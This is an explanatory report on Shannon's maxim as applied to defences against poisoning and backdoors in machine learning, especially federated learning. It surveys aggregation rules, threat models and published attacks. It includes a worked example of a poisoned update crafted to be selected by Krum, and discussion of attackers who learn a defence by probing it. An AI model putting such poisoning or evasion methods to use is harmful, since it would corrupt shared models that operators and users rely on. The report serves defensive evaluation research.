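# Shannon's maxim in machine learning: assuming the attacker knows the defence against poisoning

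## What the maxim says and which training defences it is applied to

Under Shannon's maxim, anyone who designs or judges a security system should assume that the enemy knows how it works. The maxim comes from cryptography and is named after the American mathematician Claude Shannon, who built it into a theory of ciphers in the 1940s. The idea is older, and cryptographers also call it Kerckhoffs's principle. Machine learning researchers now apply it to defences against poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training of a model. Much of that work concerns federated learning, where many clients train one shared model and a central server has to combine whatever they send. Someone testing such a server's defence under the maxim gives the attacker a description of the defence before measuring the damage.

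### Kerckhoffs and the captured codebook

Auguste Kerckhoffs's article *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in January 1883, listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. The second, and best remembered, is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it when they like. The key is the word or number that sets the cipher up for a particular group of correspondents.

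Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of a system's material part, its tables, dictionaries and machines, and he expressly excluded the key. The French army of the day used a code dictionary, and if many officers carry a copy, any engagement that one of them fights in can expose it, even if no clerk takes bribes. He also cited a case from the Napoleonic wars, in which a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida. An army that loses a key only has to agree on a new word, while replacing a dictionary means compiling a new one and getting it to every holder in the middle of a campaign.

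Kerckhoffs did not think changing keys was easy, though. Some officers argued that a cipher need only stay secure for three or four hours, since orders soon go out of date and the key can always be changed. He replied that being able to change the key freely was essential, but that the advantage was deceptive and nobody should count on it through a long campaign. The design must be strong even if the key can be replaced, because an enemy who has broken one message can read every other message under the same key.

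In the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) generalises the second and third requirements to any security system: each secret is a place where the system can break, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace. In the rest of this report, "the system" means everything the attacker is assumed to know, and "the key" means the small, replaceable secret that security is allowed to depend on.

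### Shannon's assumption, step by step

Shannon wrote the assumption down twice. The first version is in Shannon (1945), in *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, a memorandum for Bell Telephone Laboratories that was then Confidential. According to Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, it contains everything in the better-known public paper of 1949. That paper is the usual reference, and Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, begins by defining what a system is. A message $M$ becomes a cryptogram $E$ through a reversible transformation:

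$$E = T_i M$$

The index $i$ is the key. The sender draws it from a finite set, with probability $p_i$ for each value, and passes it to the receiver by a route the enemy cannot tap. A secrecy system is the family $T_1, \dots, T_m$ together with the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which means the enemy knows the family and the probabilities but not the value of $i$.

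Shannon expected readers to call this assumption unrealistic, because a codebreaker often does not know which cipher produced a message. One of his two answers is that the definition of a system is broad enough to cover this uncertainty. A codebreaker who cannot tell whether a message was encrypted with a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher (which shifts each letter by an amount set by a repeating keyword) can treat all three as one larger system. The first part of that system's key names the type of cipher, and the rest is the key for that type. The codebreaker can then assign a probability to each type.

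Hiding the type of cipher as well as the key adds little uncertainty by Shannon's own measure, $H = -\sum p_i \log p_i$. The total uncertainty is the uncertainty about the type plus the average uncertainty about the key once the type is known. Three equally likely types contribute $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, while the key of a simple substitution cipher, one of $26!$ orderings of the alphabet, contributes about 88 bits. Similarly, an operator who conceals which of eight equally likely published defences against poisoning is in use hides only 3 bits, and an attacker can prepare for all eight.

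That answer covers a choice among known designs but not a new invention, since the enemy cannot assign a probability to something nobody else has thought of. The other answer, which does apply to inventions, is that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because one must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. The 1945 memorandum mentions espionage, captured equipment and prisoners as ways this could happen.

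The word "safe" needs a little unpacking. In 1945 Shannon remarked that the enemy's ignorance can intuitively only harm the enemy, and that somebody could probably prove this, but he had not looked into it. For an attacker choosing among attacks on a defence $D$, the basic argument is short. Write $L(a, D)$ for the damage that attack $a$ does. An attacker who knows $D$ is free to ignore the knowledge and use any attack $a_0$ designed without it, so

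$$\max_a L(a, D) \;\geq\; L(a_0, D).$$

Under the maxim, a tester should estimate the left side of the inequality. However, the inequality holds for the best attack, and an attack designed with knowledge of the defence's source code can still be weaker than the best one.

Shannon compared the maxim to the assumption in game theory that the opponent "finds out" the strategy of play. In both fields, he wrote, the assumption sharply defines what the opponent knows. In game theory, the opponent learns the strategy, which may include random choices, but not the outcome of each choice. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads loses every round once the opponent notices, but a player who tosses the coin loses nothing on average by announcing it.

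Shannon observed that a cipher with a single fixed transformation, and so only one possible key, has no secrecy at all. The codebreaker has the same information as the intended reader and can apply the same inverse. A defence against poisoning with fixed rules, fixed settings and no hidden part has the same weakness. Under the maxim, the attacker can run the defence's code and see in advance which inputs it will accept. The defence may still work, but it has to rely on something other than secrecy, such as the attacker controlling only a few of the clients.

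Writers often credit Shannon with a longer sentence, which tells designers to expect an enemy who will "immediately gain full familiarity" with whatever they build. The sentence is not in the 1949 passage where he states and defends the assumption, nor in the matching section of the 1945 memorandum. Petitcolas gives only the short form, "the enemy knows the system". So does an undated entry on Crypto Wiki, which adds that Shannon may have arrived at the idea independently of Kerckhoffs. The longer wording circulates next to the short one, joined to it by an "i.e.", and reads like somebody's gloss that was later put in quotation marks. Without a page reference, it is best treated as a paraphrase. It also changes the claim, because Shannon defended the assumption as realistic on the grounds that the enemy would "eventually" find out, which allows for a secret design to delay the enemy for a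 while, whereas "immediately" rules out any delay.

### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoning attack happens while a model is learning. In data poisoning, the attacker adds crafted examples to the training set, and in model poisoning, the attacker directly alters the updates that a participant sends to a server. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits Biggio and colleagues with a formal account that distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker manipulates the inputs to an already trained model.

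Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything. Poisoning that plants a backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker, which it mistakes for speed-limit signs.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that the trigger of a backdoor planted through poisoned data cannot be the attacker's key in the cryptographer's sense. The proof represents the backdoor by a verifier $V$, a test that picks out the inputs that activate the backdoor. Planting $V$ by poisoning, in a feasible amount of computing time, amounts to teaching $V$ to the model from samples. A defender with as many labelled samples as the attacker used can therefore rerun the attacker's procedure and recover a close approximation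 of $V$, a shortcut that a codebreaker does not have with a real cipher. The theorem assumes the defender has these labelled samples, and getting them is much of the difficulty in practice.

### One round of federated learning

In federated learning the clients, which may be phones or hospitals, keep their data to themselves. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, a long list of parameters $w_t$, and sends it to $n$ selected clients. Client $i$ trains the model on its own data and returns an update $u_i$, the change it would like to make to the parameters. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule $A$ and moves the global model accordingly:

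$$w_{t+1} = w_t + A(u_1, \dots, u_n)$$

In federated learning, the server usually combines clients' updates by taking a weighted average, as *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) explains. To protect privacy, the server sees neither the clients' data nor their training, and the paper's attacker exploits this. The attacker controls a few clients, usually just one, and tries to make the global model misclassify a handful of chosen inputs with high confidence. In this setting, model poisoning includes the cruder method of training on mislabelled data, since a malicious client can send any update that such data would produce, as well as many others.

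A server-side defence can act at three points in the round. Before aggregation, the server can inspect the updates and discard or shrink suspicious ones. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), for example, looks for bad updates by clustering errors in activation maps, which record how a network's internal units respond to an input. During aggregation, the server can replace the average with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot shift far. After aggregation, it can try to repair the new global model, for example by pruning units that seem to serve only a backdoor. The position matters to an attacker who knows the defence because it determines whether a poisoned update has to pass a filter, shift the result of a robust rule, or survive a repair.

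Kerckhoffs's military argument only partly applies to this arrangement. The clients never hold the server's rule, so capturing a phone does not reveal it the way capturing an officer revealed the dictionary. Shannon's expectation that a system will be found out eventually fits better, because developers publish their methods and employees change jobs. A malicious client also receives the new global model whenever the server selects that client, and can compare the model with what each well-known rule would have produced.

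### Mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum

The plain mean is

$$A_{\text{mean}}(u_1, \dots, u_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i.$$

One malicious client is enough to defeat averaging. If client 1 knows the other updates, it can make the average equal any vector $v$ by sending $u_1 = nv - \sum_{i=2}^{n} u_i$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that takes a linear combination of the updates, whatever the weights, can tolerate a single Byzantine participant, meaning one that may send anything.

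Two of the standard replacements treat each parameter separately. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) attributes both to Yin and colleagues. For parameter $j$, the server sorts the $n$ submitted values so that $u_{(1)j} \leq \dots \leq u_{(n)j}$. The median rule takes the middle value, or the average of the middle two when $n$ is even:

$$A_{\text{med}}(u_1, \dots, u_n)_j = \operatorname{median}\{u_{1j}, \dots, u_{nj}\}$$

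The trimmed mean drops the $\beta$ largest and $\beta$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$A_{\text{trim}}(u_1, \dots, u_n)_j = \frac{1}{n - 2\beta}\sum_{k=\beta+1}^{n-\beta} u_{(k)j}$$

The operator must choose $\beta$, which requires some idea of how many clients are malicious. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) records the guarantee that the error shrinks at the best possible rate if $\beta$ is at least the number of malicious clients and less than $n/2$, and the training objective is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The median's guarantee also requires strong convexity. Neural networks' objectives are not strongly convex, so both results are encouraging for them but do not prove that the defences work.

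Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, looks at whole updates and picks one of them. Suppose the operator expects at most $f$ malicious clients. For each update $u_i$, the server finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it, a set written $N_i$ here, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2, \qquad A_{\text{Krum}}(u_1, \dots, u_n) = u_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\min_i s_i$$

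The update with the lowest score becomes the result for the round. The reasoning is that honest updates cluster together, so an update in the middle of a cluster is probably honest.

Krum's guarantee has conditions too, which *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets out. There must be at least $2f + 3$ clients, and the honest gradients (the directions of steepest change that the clients compute from their data) must not be too noisy. Write $h = n - f$ for the number of honest clients, $g$ for the true gradient, which the honest gradients match on average, and $\sigma^2$ for their variance, the expected squared distance from $g$. The condition is then

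$$C\,\sigma^2 < \lVert g \rVert^2, \qquad C = 2h + \frac{2f\,\bigl[(h-2) + f(h-1)\bigr]}{h-f-2}.$$

With 20 clients of which 4 are malicious, the factor $C$ is about 91. The variance of the honest gradients must then be less than about a ninetieth of the squared length of the true gradient, which gets harder to satisfy as training converges and the true gradient shrinks towards zero. Krum also measures distance over the whole vector, so an update can be close to the others overall while a few of its parameters are badly off.

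Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better in regimes they consider realistic.

A small calculation shows why the maxim matters for rules like these. Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter. Four are honest and send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.025. The fifth is malicious and wants the result to be as high as possible. The operator has set $\beta = 1$ and $f = 1$.

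| Rule | Result if the attacker sends 100 | Result if the attacker sends 1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.82 | 1.08 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Krum | 1.10 | 1.29 |

Krum does as well as the median against the crude attack of sending 100. But if the attacker sends 1.29, that value is close to 1.3 and fairly close to 1.1, so it gets the lowest score of the five and Krum selects it. Testing only with 100 would have missed this. The damage is small here because the attacker can't move the result past the highest honest value. A real model has millions of parameters and trains over many rounds, so small shifts can add up.

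To find 1.29, the attacker had to know both the rule and the four honest updates, and the maxim covers only the rule. Shannon made a similar distinction for ciphers. He assumed the enemy knew how probable each message was but not which one the sender had chosen, and in the 1945 memorandum he left even those probabilities out of his definition of the system. Some evaluations assume the attacker knows more than Shannon did. *PoCQ* (2026) describes a defence for federated learning without a central server, in which no participant ever sees more than a small committee's share of the updates. The paper nevertheless gives its strongest attackers every honest update in the round, to test the defence against the best published attacks rather than versions weakened by the protocol.

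## Writing down what the attacker knows

A threat model states an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and Shannon's maxim covers only part of the knowledge. A tester who grants "full knowledge" may be giving the attacker every honest client's data without saying so, while one who writes "black-box attacker" may leave readers unsure whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule. Testers can avoid both problems by listing each thing an attacker could know and recording whether they assume the attacker knows it, and why.

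Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, wrote the attacker's knowledge as a list of four components:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features the model uses, $f$ the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and $w$ the model's parameters and settings. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and trains a stand-in model on similar data from elsewhere. Biggio and Roli were sceptical of the label "zero knowledge", because anyone who knows that a network classifies animals also knows roughly what its training pictures looked like.

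### Seven items for a server-side defence

A server that defends against poisoning needs a finer list, because the four components lump the defence together with everything else about the learning algorithm. Seven items are worth separating:

1. The defence algorithm, meaning which rule, filter or repair step the server runs, and in what order.
2. Its settings, such as $\beta$ in the trimmed mean or $f$ in Krum.
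3. Its random draws, such as which clients the server selects in a round or what noise it adds.
4. Any data the server holds, such as a small clean dataset on which it checks updates.
5. The model, both its architecture and its current parameters.
6. The honest clients' data.
7. The honest clients' updates in the current round.

Under the maxim, the attacker knows the algorithm and its settings. The settings are included because an operator usually fixes them for a whole training run, and because there are few sensible values to try. With 50 clients in a round, $\beta$ has to be below 25, so keeping it secret hides fewer than five bits of information.

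The maxim by itself gives the attacker none of the other five items. Random draws are like the key in Shannon's definition of a system. The attacker knows that the server picks 50 clients at random, but not which 50 it will pick next. Similarly, the attacker may know that there is a validation set on the server, how large it is and what kind of source it came from, without having the examples.

Whether the attacker knows the model depends on how often the server selects a malicious client. If the attacker controls a share $M$ of a large population and the server selects $n$ clients at random, the chance of seeing the model in a given round is

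$$1 - (1 - M)^n.$$

With $n = 50$, an attacker who controls 20% of the clients sees the model in practically every round, while one who controls 0.01% sees it about once in 200 rounds. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a study of poisoning in deployed federated systems, add that an attacker has to break into a device to read the model. A phone makes its everyday predictions with a different model from the one in training, so an attacker learns nothing useful by querying it from outside.

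Neither Kerckhoffs nor Shannon gives any reason to assume that the attacker knows the honest clients' data. A tester may still give the attacker that data and the clients' updates to find an upper bound on the damage. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* does this openly and describes the case as having limited applicability in practice. A tester who does this should say so, because readers cannot infer it from a statement that the evaluation follows the maxim.

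A finished entry might read as follows. The server selects 50 clients at random in each round and applies the trimmed mean with $\beta = 5$. The attacker knows this procedure and $\beta$, but not which clients the server will select next. The attacker has the data on the compromised devices and receives the model whenever the server selects one of them, but does not see any other client's data or updates.

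It helps to fill in the same list for the operator. In the experiments in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, the operator knows the exact number of compromised clients, so the trimmed mean always trims the right amount. This assumption is cautious in a paper about attacks, since a real operator would do worse, but in a paper proposing a defence it would overstate how well the defence works.

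### What may stay secret

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out conditions for holding a value back from the attacker. Their guide concerns evasion of trained models, but the conditions apply more widely. They start from the maxim, which they apply even to black-box threat models. The defender may keep a small amount of information hidden, but has to justify doing so, and the information should generally satisfy two conditions:

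- The secret must be easy to replace. If it leaks, the defender needs an efficient way to generate a new one.
- The secret must resist extraction. Somebody who can query the system should not be able to learn anything about it.

The replacement condition is close to Kerckhoffs's requirement that correspondents can change the key when they like. The extraction condition matters more for machine learning systems than it did for codebooks, because strangers can keep querying a deployed model.

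Carlini and colleagues say a defence may draw fresh random numbers every time it classifies an input, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. In their other example, a defence adds one fixed random vector to all of the network's outputs. This defence fails because an attacker can recover the secret vector by subtracting the output they expected from the output they observed.

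In federated learning, a training round can serve as a query. The attacker sends an update and, if the server selects one of the compromised clients again soon, sees what happened to the model. Norm-bounding is a simple defence in which the server shrinks any update longer than a threshold $\tau$ to length $\tau$ and then averages the updates. An operator can replace $\tau$ in seconds, so it passes the replacement condition. But the attacker can send a very long update in a direction in which honest clients hardly ever move the model. The server shrinks it to length $\tau$ and divides by the number of updates, $n$, so the model moves by about $\tau/n$ in that direction. An attacker who knows $n$ can then work out $\tau$, so the threshold should be classed as a setting rather than a secret.

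The random selection of clients is easier to replace. The server makes a new draw each round, and with a sound random number generator the old draws don't help an attacker predict the next. A server's validation set is harder to replace because someone must collect and label new data, and each update the server accepts or rejects may reveal a little about what is in the set. Honest clients' data cannot be replaced at all, since a hospital cannot change its patients' medical histories after a leak. That data is therefore not a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, even if an operator has good reason to believe it will stay private.

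Carlini and colleagues also reject evaluations in which the attacker does not know there is a defence. They regard surviving such an attacker as a bare minimum that does not show how a defence would fare against later attacks. Carlini and David Wagner had used this kind of attacker in a 2017 paper to show that some defences failed even against it. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues express regret that the earlier paper did not state this purpose, and ask researchers to stop citing it in support of the weaker threat model.

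### What published threat models grant

Researchers who design defences for federated learning make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *G2uardFL* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defends against backdoors by clustering a graph to group similar clients. It assumes the attacker doesn't know how the server aggregates updates or what defence it runs, though the attacker may try to probe for this information. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) has clients inspect one another's models inside protected hardware, and assumes the attacker knows every algorithm the server or the clients execute. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) is a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours in a network. It assumes the attacker knows the aggregation rule and its settings but not the layout of the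 network.

| Source | Defence algorithm | Settings | Honest clients' data and updates | Share of clients controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Unknown, but the attacker may probe | Unknown | Not stated | Up to 50% |
| *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* | Known in some tests, unknown in others | Not listed separately | Known in some tests, unknown in others | Under 50%, 20% by default |
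| Rieger and colleagues | Known | Not listed separately | Protected hardware shields the updates | Under 50% |
| Bouchiha and colleagues | Known | Known | Data unknown, neighbours' updates visible | 15% by default |

Yu and colleagues' assumption that the attacker does not know the defence is hard to reconcile with its publication, because anyone can learn it from the paper. Their threat model also allows for probing, which weakens the assumption further. They mention 3DFed, an attack that plants indicators in its updates and uses the feedback from one round to improve the next. If an attacker can learn about the defence this way, the attacker's ignorance protects the operator only temporarily, much as Shannon expected. They report that with 25% of clients malicious, their defence cut the success rate of backdoor attacks to 10.61% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Because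 their threat model excludes attackers who know the defence, an operator cannot assume that this figure would hold against someone who had studied the clustering method.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* is the only one of the four papers to vary the attacker's knowledge of the aggregation rule separately from knowledge of the honest clients' data, so a reader can see how much each helps the attacker. It also notes that a service provider may publish the rule to win users' trust, which is a practical reason to assume the attacker knows it. An attacker who does not know the rule designs the attack against an assumed one, and the attack then works against other rules with varying success.

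In the setting of Bouchiha and colleagues, Kerckhoffs's argument about captured dictionaries applies fully to the aggregation rule. Every client runs the rule itself, so an attacker who takes over one client obtains a copy of it. The layout of the network is different, because no client needs a map of it to take part, and capturing one client reveals only its neighbours.

### Who commits first

An attacker cannot know a defence that does not exist yet, so a threat model also has to state who moves first. Write $L(a, D)$ for the damage that attack $a$ does to defence $D$, as before. If the server fixes its defence and the attacker then chooses the best attack on it, the lowest damage the server can secure is

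$$\min_D \max_a L(a, D).$$

If the attacker has to commit first and the server chooses its defence afterwards, the damage is

$$\max_a \min_D L(a, D).$$

Going last never hurts. For any attack $a_0$ and any defence $D_0$,

$$\min_D L(a_0, D) \;\leq\; L(a_0, D_0) \;\leq\; \max_a L(a, D_0).$$

This holds for every pair, including the attack that makes the left side as large as possible and the defence that makes the right side as small as possible, so

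$$\max_a \min_D L(a, D) \;\leq\; \min_D \max_a L(a, D).$$

The earlier example with five clients shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the server can use only the mean or Krum, and the attacker can send only 100 or 1.29. The damage is how far the result exceeds the honest average of 1.025.

| Rule | Damage if the attacker sends 100 | Damage if the attacker sends 1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.80 | 0.05 |
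| Krum | 0.08 | 0.27 |

If the server has to choose its rule first, it chooses Krum, the attacker sends 1.29, and the damage is 0.27. If the attacker has to choose first, the server can use Krum against 100 and the mean against 1.29, so the attacker does better to send 100, and the damage is only 0.08. The order stops mattering if the server can also choose the median. The median limits the damage to 0.08 whichever value the attacker sends, so a server with a rule like this loses nothing by announcing it.

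Designing a defence means working on the whole expression $\min_D \max_a L(a, D)$, while testing one means estimating only the inner maximum for a given $D$.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) analyses a case in which the poisoner has to commit to an attack before the defender trains a model. Two tools, Fawkes and LowKey, make small changes to people's photos before they post them. If a company scrapes the photos and trains a facial recognition model on them, the changes are meant to leave the model unable to recognise those people in ordinary pictures. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads. In poisoning terms, the person posting photos is the attacker and the company is the defender.

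Nobody can alter a photo once a company has scraped it, but the company can choose its training method later and switch whenever a better one appears. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game in rounds, in which the trainer keeps all photos from earlier rounds. If the trainer finds a method that resists the tools people used up to some date, it can train on photos from before that date and ignore everything since. Faces change slowly, so the old photos stay useful for years.

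The experiments used photos of 530 celebrities, with 20 of them in turn playing the user who poisons their pictures. The tools worked against an ordinary recognition model, with error rates of 55% to 77% for protected users compared with 8% for everyone else. But when the trainer ran the public tools on other people's photos and taught a model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike, the error rate for protected users fell to the average. A trainer who knew nothing about the tools could also wait for newer recognition models. Version 1.0 of Fawkes fooled the model it targeted every time but failed against newer ones, including a version of OpenAI's CLIP image model adapted to faces. LowKey failed against the CLIP model too. Updating Fawkes did not help people who had used the old version. When half of a user's photos carried the original Fawkes changes and half the new ones, the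 error rate was 6%, even on the model the new version targeted.

Here the maxim applies to the people posting photos. They commit first, so they should assume that the other side knows their method. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that evasion reverses this order, since a deployed model has to stay fixed while attackers adapt to it.

Federated learning usually resembles evasion in this respect. The operator chooses an aggregation rule before training starts, and the attacker then has hundreds of rounds in which to send an update, look at the resulting model and adjust. The attacker cannot take back a poisoned update any more than a scraped photo, but this does little to help the server, because honest clients have already started their next round of training from the model that the update helped to produce. The operator could switch rules between rounds, and the attacker would then have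 to work out the new one. Unless the evaluation includes a change of rule, the tester should let the attacker respond to the fixed rule in every round.

Some attackers in federated learning can tamper with the data on a phone but cannot read the model, so they cannot adapt this way. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such an attacker can realistically poison the data only once, before training begins. They still assume that the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule, which was set earlier and can be learned without seeing the model.

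### Attackers who see the training data and attackers who do not

An attacker who acts before the learner draws its training examples may know what the data will generally look like but not which examples it will contain. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that this difference can decide whether an attack succeeds.

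Their setting is feature selection, where the aim is to find which of many measurements bear on an outcome, such as which patient characteristics affect the severity of a disease. The learner uses the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\lVert Y - X\theta \rVert_2^2 + \frac{2\lambda}{n}\lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

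The learner selects the features with non-zero coefficients. The attacker adds $k$ rows of data, each of limited size, and wins if the selection changes. Deng and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants an irrelevant feature to look like a cause of a disease, so that it can advertise a medicine.

Both attackers know the algorithm and the distribution of the data. The data-oblivious attacker has to write the poisoned rows before the learner draws its sample $S$, and the data-aware attacker writes them afterwards, having seen $S$. Seeing the sample cannot reduce the best attacker's expected success, by the same reasoning as for the order of moves:

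$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[L(a, S)\bigr] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\max_a L(a, S)\Bigr]$$

By the theorem, the gap can be almost as wide as possible. Let $k$ be any number of poisoned rows, and let $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$ be any two probabilities between 0 and 1, such as 1% and 99%. There is then a problem with normally distributed data in which no data-oblivious attacker succeeds with probability above $\varepsilon_1$, while some data-aware attacker succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon_2$.

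The proof relies on the fact that, with enough irrelevant features, at least one is likely to line up with the outcome in the sample by chance, closely enough for $k$ extra rows to push it into the selection. An attacker who can see the sample looks for that feature and puts all the poison there. Without the sample, the attacker has to guess, because every irrelevant feature had the same chance of being the vulnerable one. Spreading the poison over all of them also fails, since the limit on the size of each row leaves too little for any single feature.

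Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. On synthetic data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, an attacker who picked a feature blindly needed far more poisoned rows than one who had seen all the data. In two noisy medical datasets of gene measurements, seeing half the data was not enough to find the most vulnerable feature. Partial knowledge helped sooner on MNIST, a less noisy collection of handwritten digits.

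They argue that relying on secret data is different from security by obscurity, because the attacker knows every detail of the algorithm and only the random sampling stays hidden, as with a cryptographic key. This fits Shannon's definition of a system, but it does not meet the replacement condition, because an operator whose training data leaks cannot recover quickly. The theorem also concerns specially constructed linear regression problems. It shows that hiding the data can help a great deal, but not how much it would help a neural network that thousands of phones train together.

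In federated learning, how much an attacker gains from seeing the honest clients' data and models seems to depend on the defence. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* reports attacks on a simple classifier for MNIST digits with 20 of 100 clients compromised. Under the trimmed mean, the error rate was 0.12 without an attack, 0.23 when the attacker saw only the compromised clients' data and models, and 0.52 when the attacker saw everyone's. Under Krum, the rates were 0.14, 0.72 and 0.80. Keeping the honest clients' data and models private therefore prevented most of the added error under the trimmed mean, but very little of it under Krum.

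Knowledge of honest updates can also change whether a defence is judged effective. Shejwalkar (2023), in *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, tested a filter called Divide-and-Conquer on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 20% of clients malicious. The filter could not stop the attacks when the attacker knew the honest clients' gradients, but it stopped all of them when the attacker did not. Reporting only one of these results would mislead an operator, so this knowledge should be listed separately in the results as well as in the threat model.

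### Are these attackers realistic?

Some researchers think the field has spent too much effort on attackers who do not exist. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the most detailed version of this argument, focusing on federated learning. The attacks they review assume that up to 25% of clients are malicious, and the defences assume up to 50%. Google's keyboard app Gboard has around a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At about \$25 per device, by their estimate, those phones would cost more than \$6 billion. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who tampers with data, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and alters the updates directly.

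At those levels, training still worked even when the server used the plain mean. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models on three datasets, including Purchase, which contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

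Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, which seems generous for the right-hand column. They also say that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a commercial service, and by that standard losing ten points on FEMNIST is serious. Their results for servers with a robust aggregation rule are more reassuring. Even with 1% of clients malicious, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, and norm-bounding, which takes little computation, did as well as more elaborate rules.

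Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, reached a similar view by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry. Outsiders could not access the training data of 71.6% of respondents, by their own account, and 6.6% said their data was public. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. Few respondents used data that an outsider could plausibly alter to that extent, because they tended to take either a large fraction of their data from public sources or none. Grosse and colleagues still did not dismiss the threat of poisoning. All six kinds of attack they examined were possible for some respondents, and nearly half of the respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, which an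 attacker could have poisoned beforehand.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a broader version of the objection in the title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, adding that outsiders have no access to a deployed model's gradients and that its owners do not design it for outsiders to query. Both later papers are about evasion, and their argument applies only partly to poisoning, because a selected client in federated learning routinely receives the model's parameters.

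These objections mostly concern what attackers can control and what data or models they can see, so they have much less force against the assumption that attackers know the defence. Grosse and colleagues asked about access to data, models and outputs, so their survey can't be used to estimate how often outsiders learn which defence a company uses. Shejwalkar and colleagues want threat models to be realistic above all, yet they still assume that both of their realistic attackers know the server's aggregation rule. Their reassuring results for robust rules therefore already follow the maxim, and the small number of malicious clients limits the damage.

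There is a good economic reason to treat the two assumptions differently. Each additional phone costs the attacker money and adds to the risk of detection. Learning the aggregation rule may only require reading a paper or talking to a former employee, and one person who learns it can tell everyone else. Known attackers have used simple methods so far, which helps in deciding how much to spend on defence this year but is weak evidence about what they would do if those methods stopped working.

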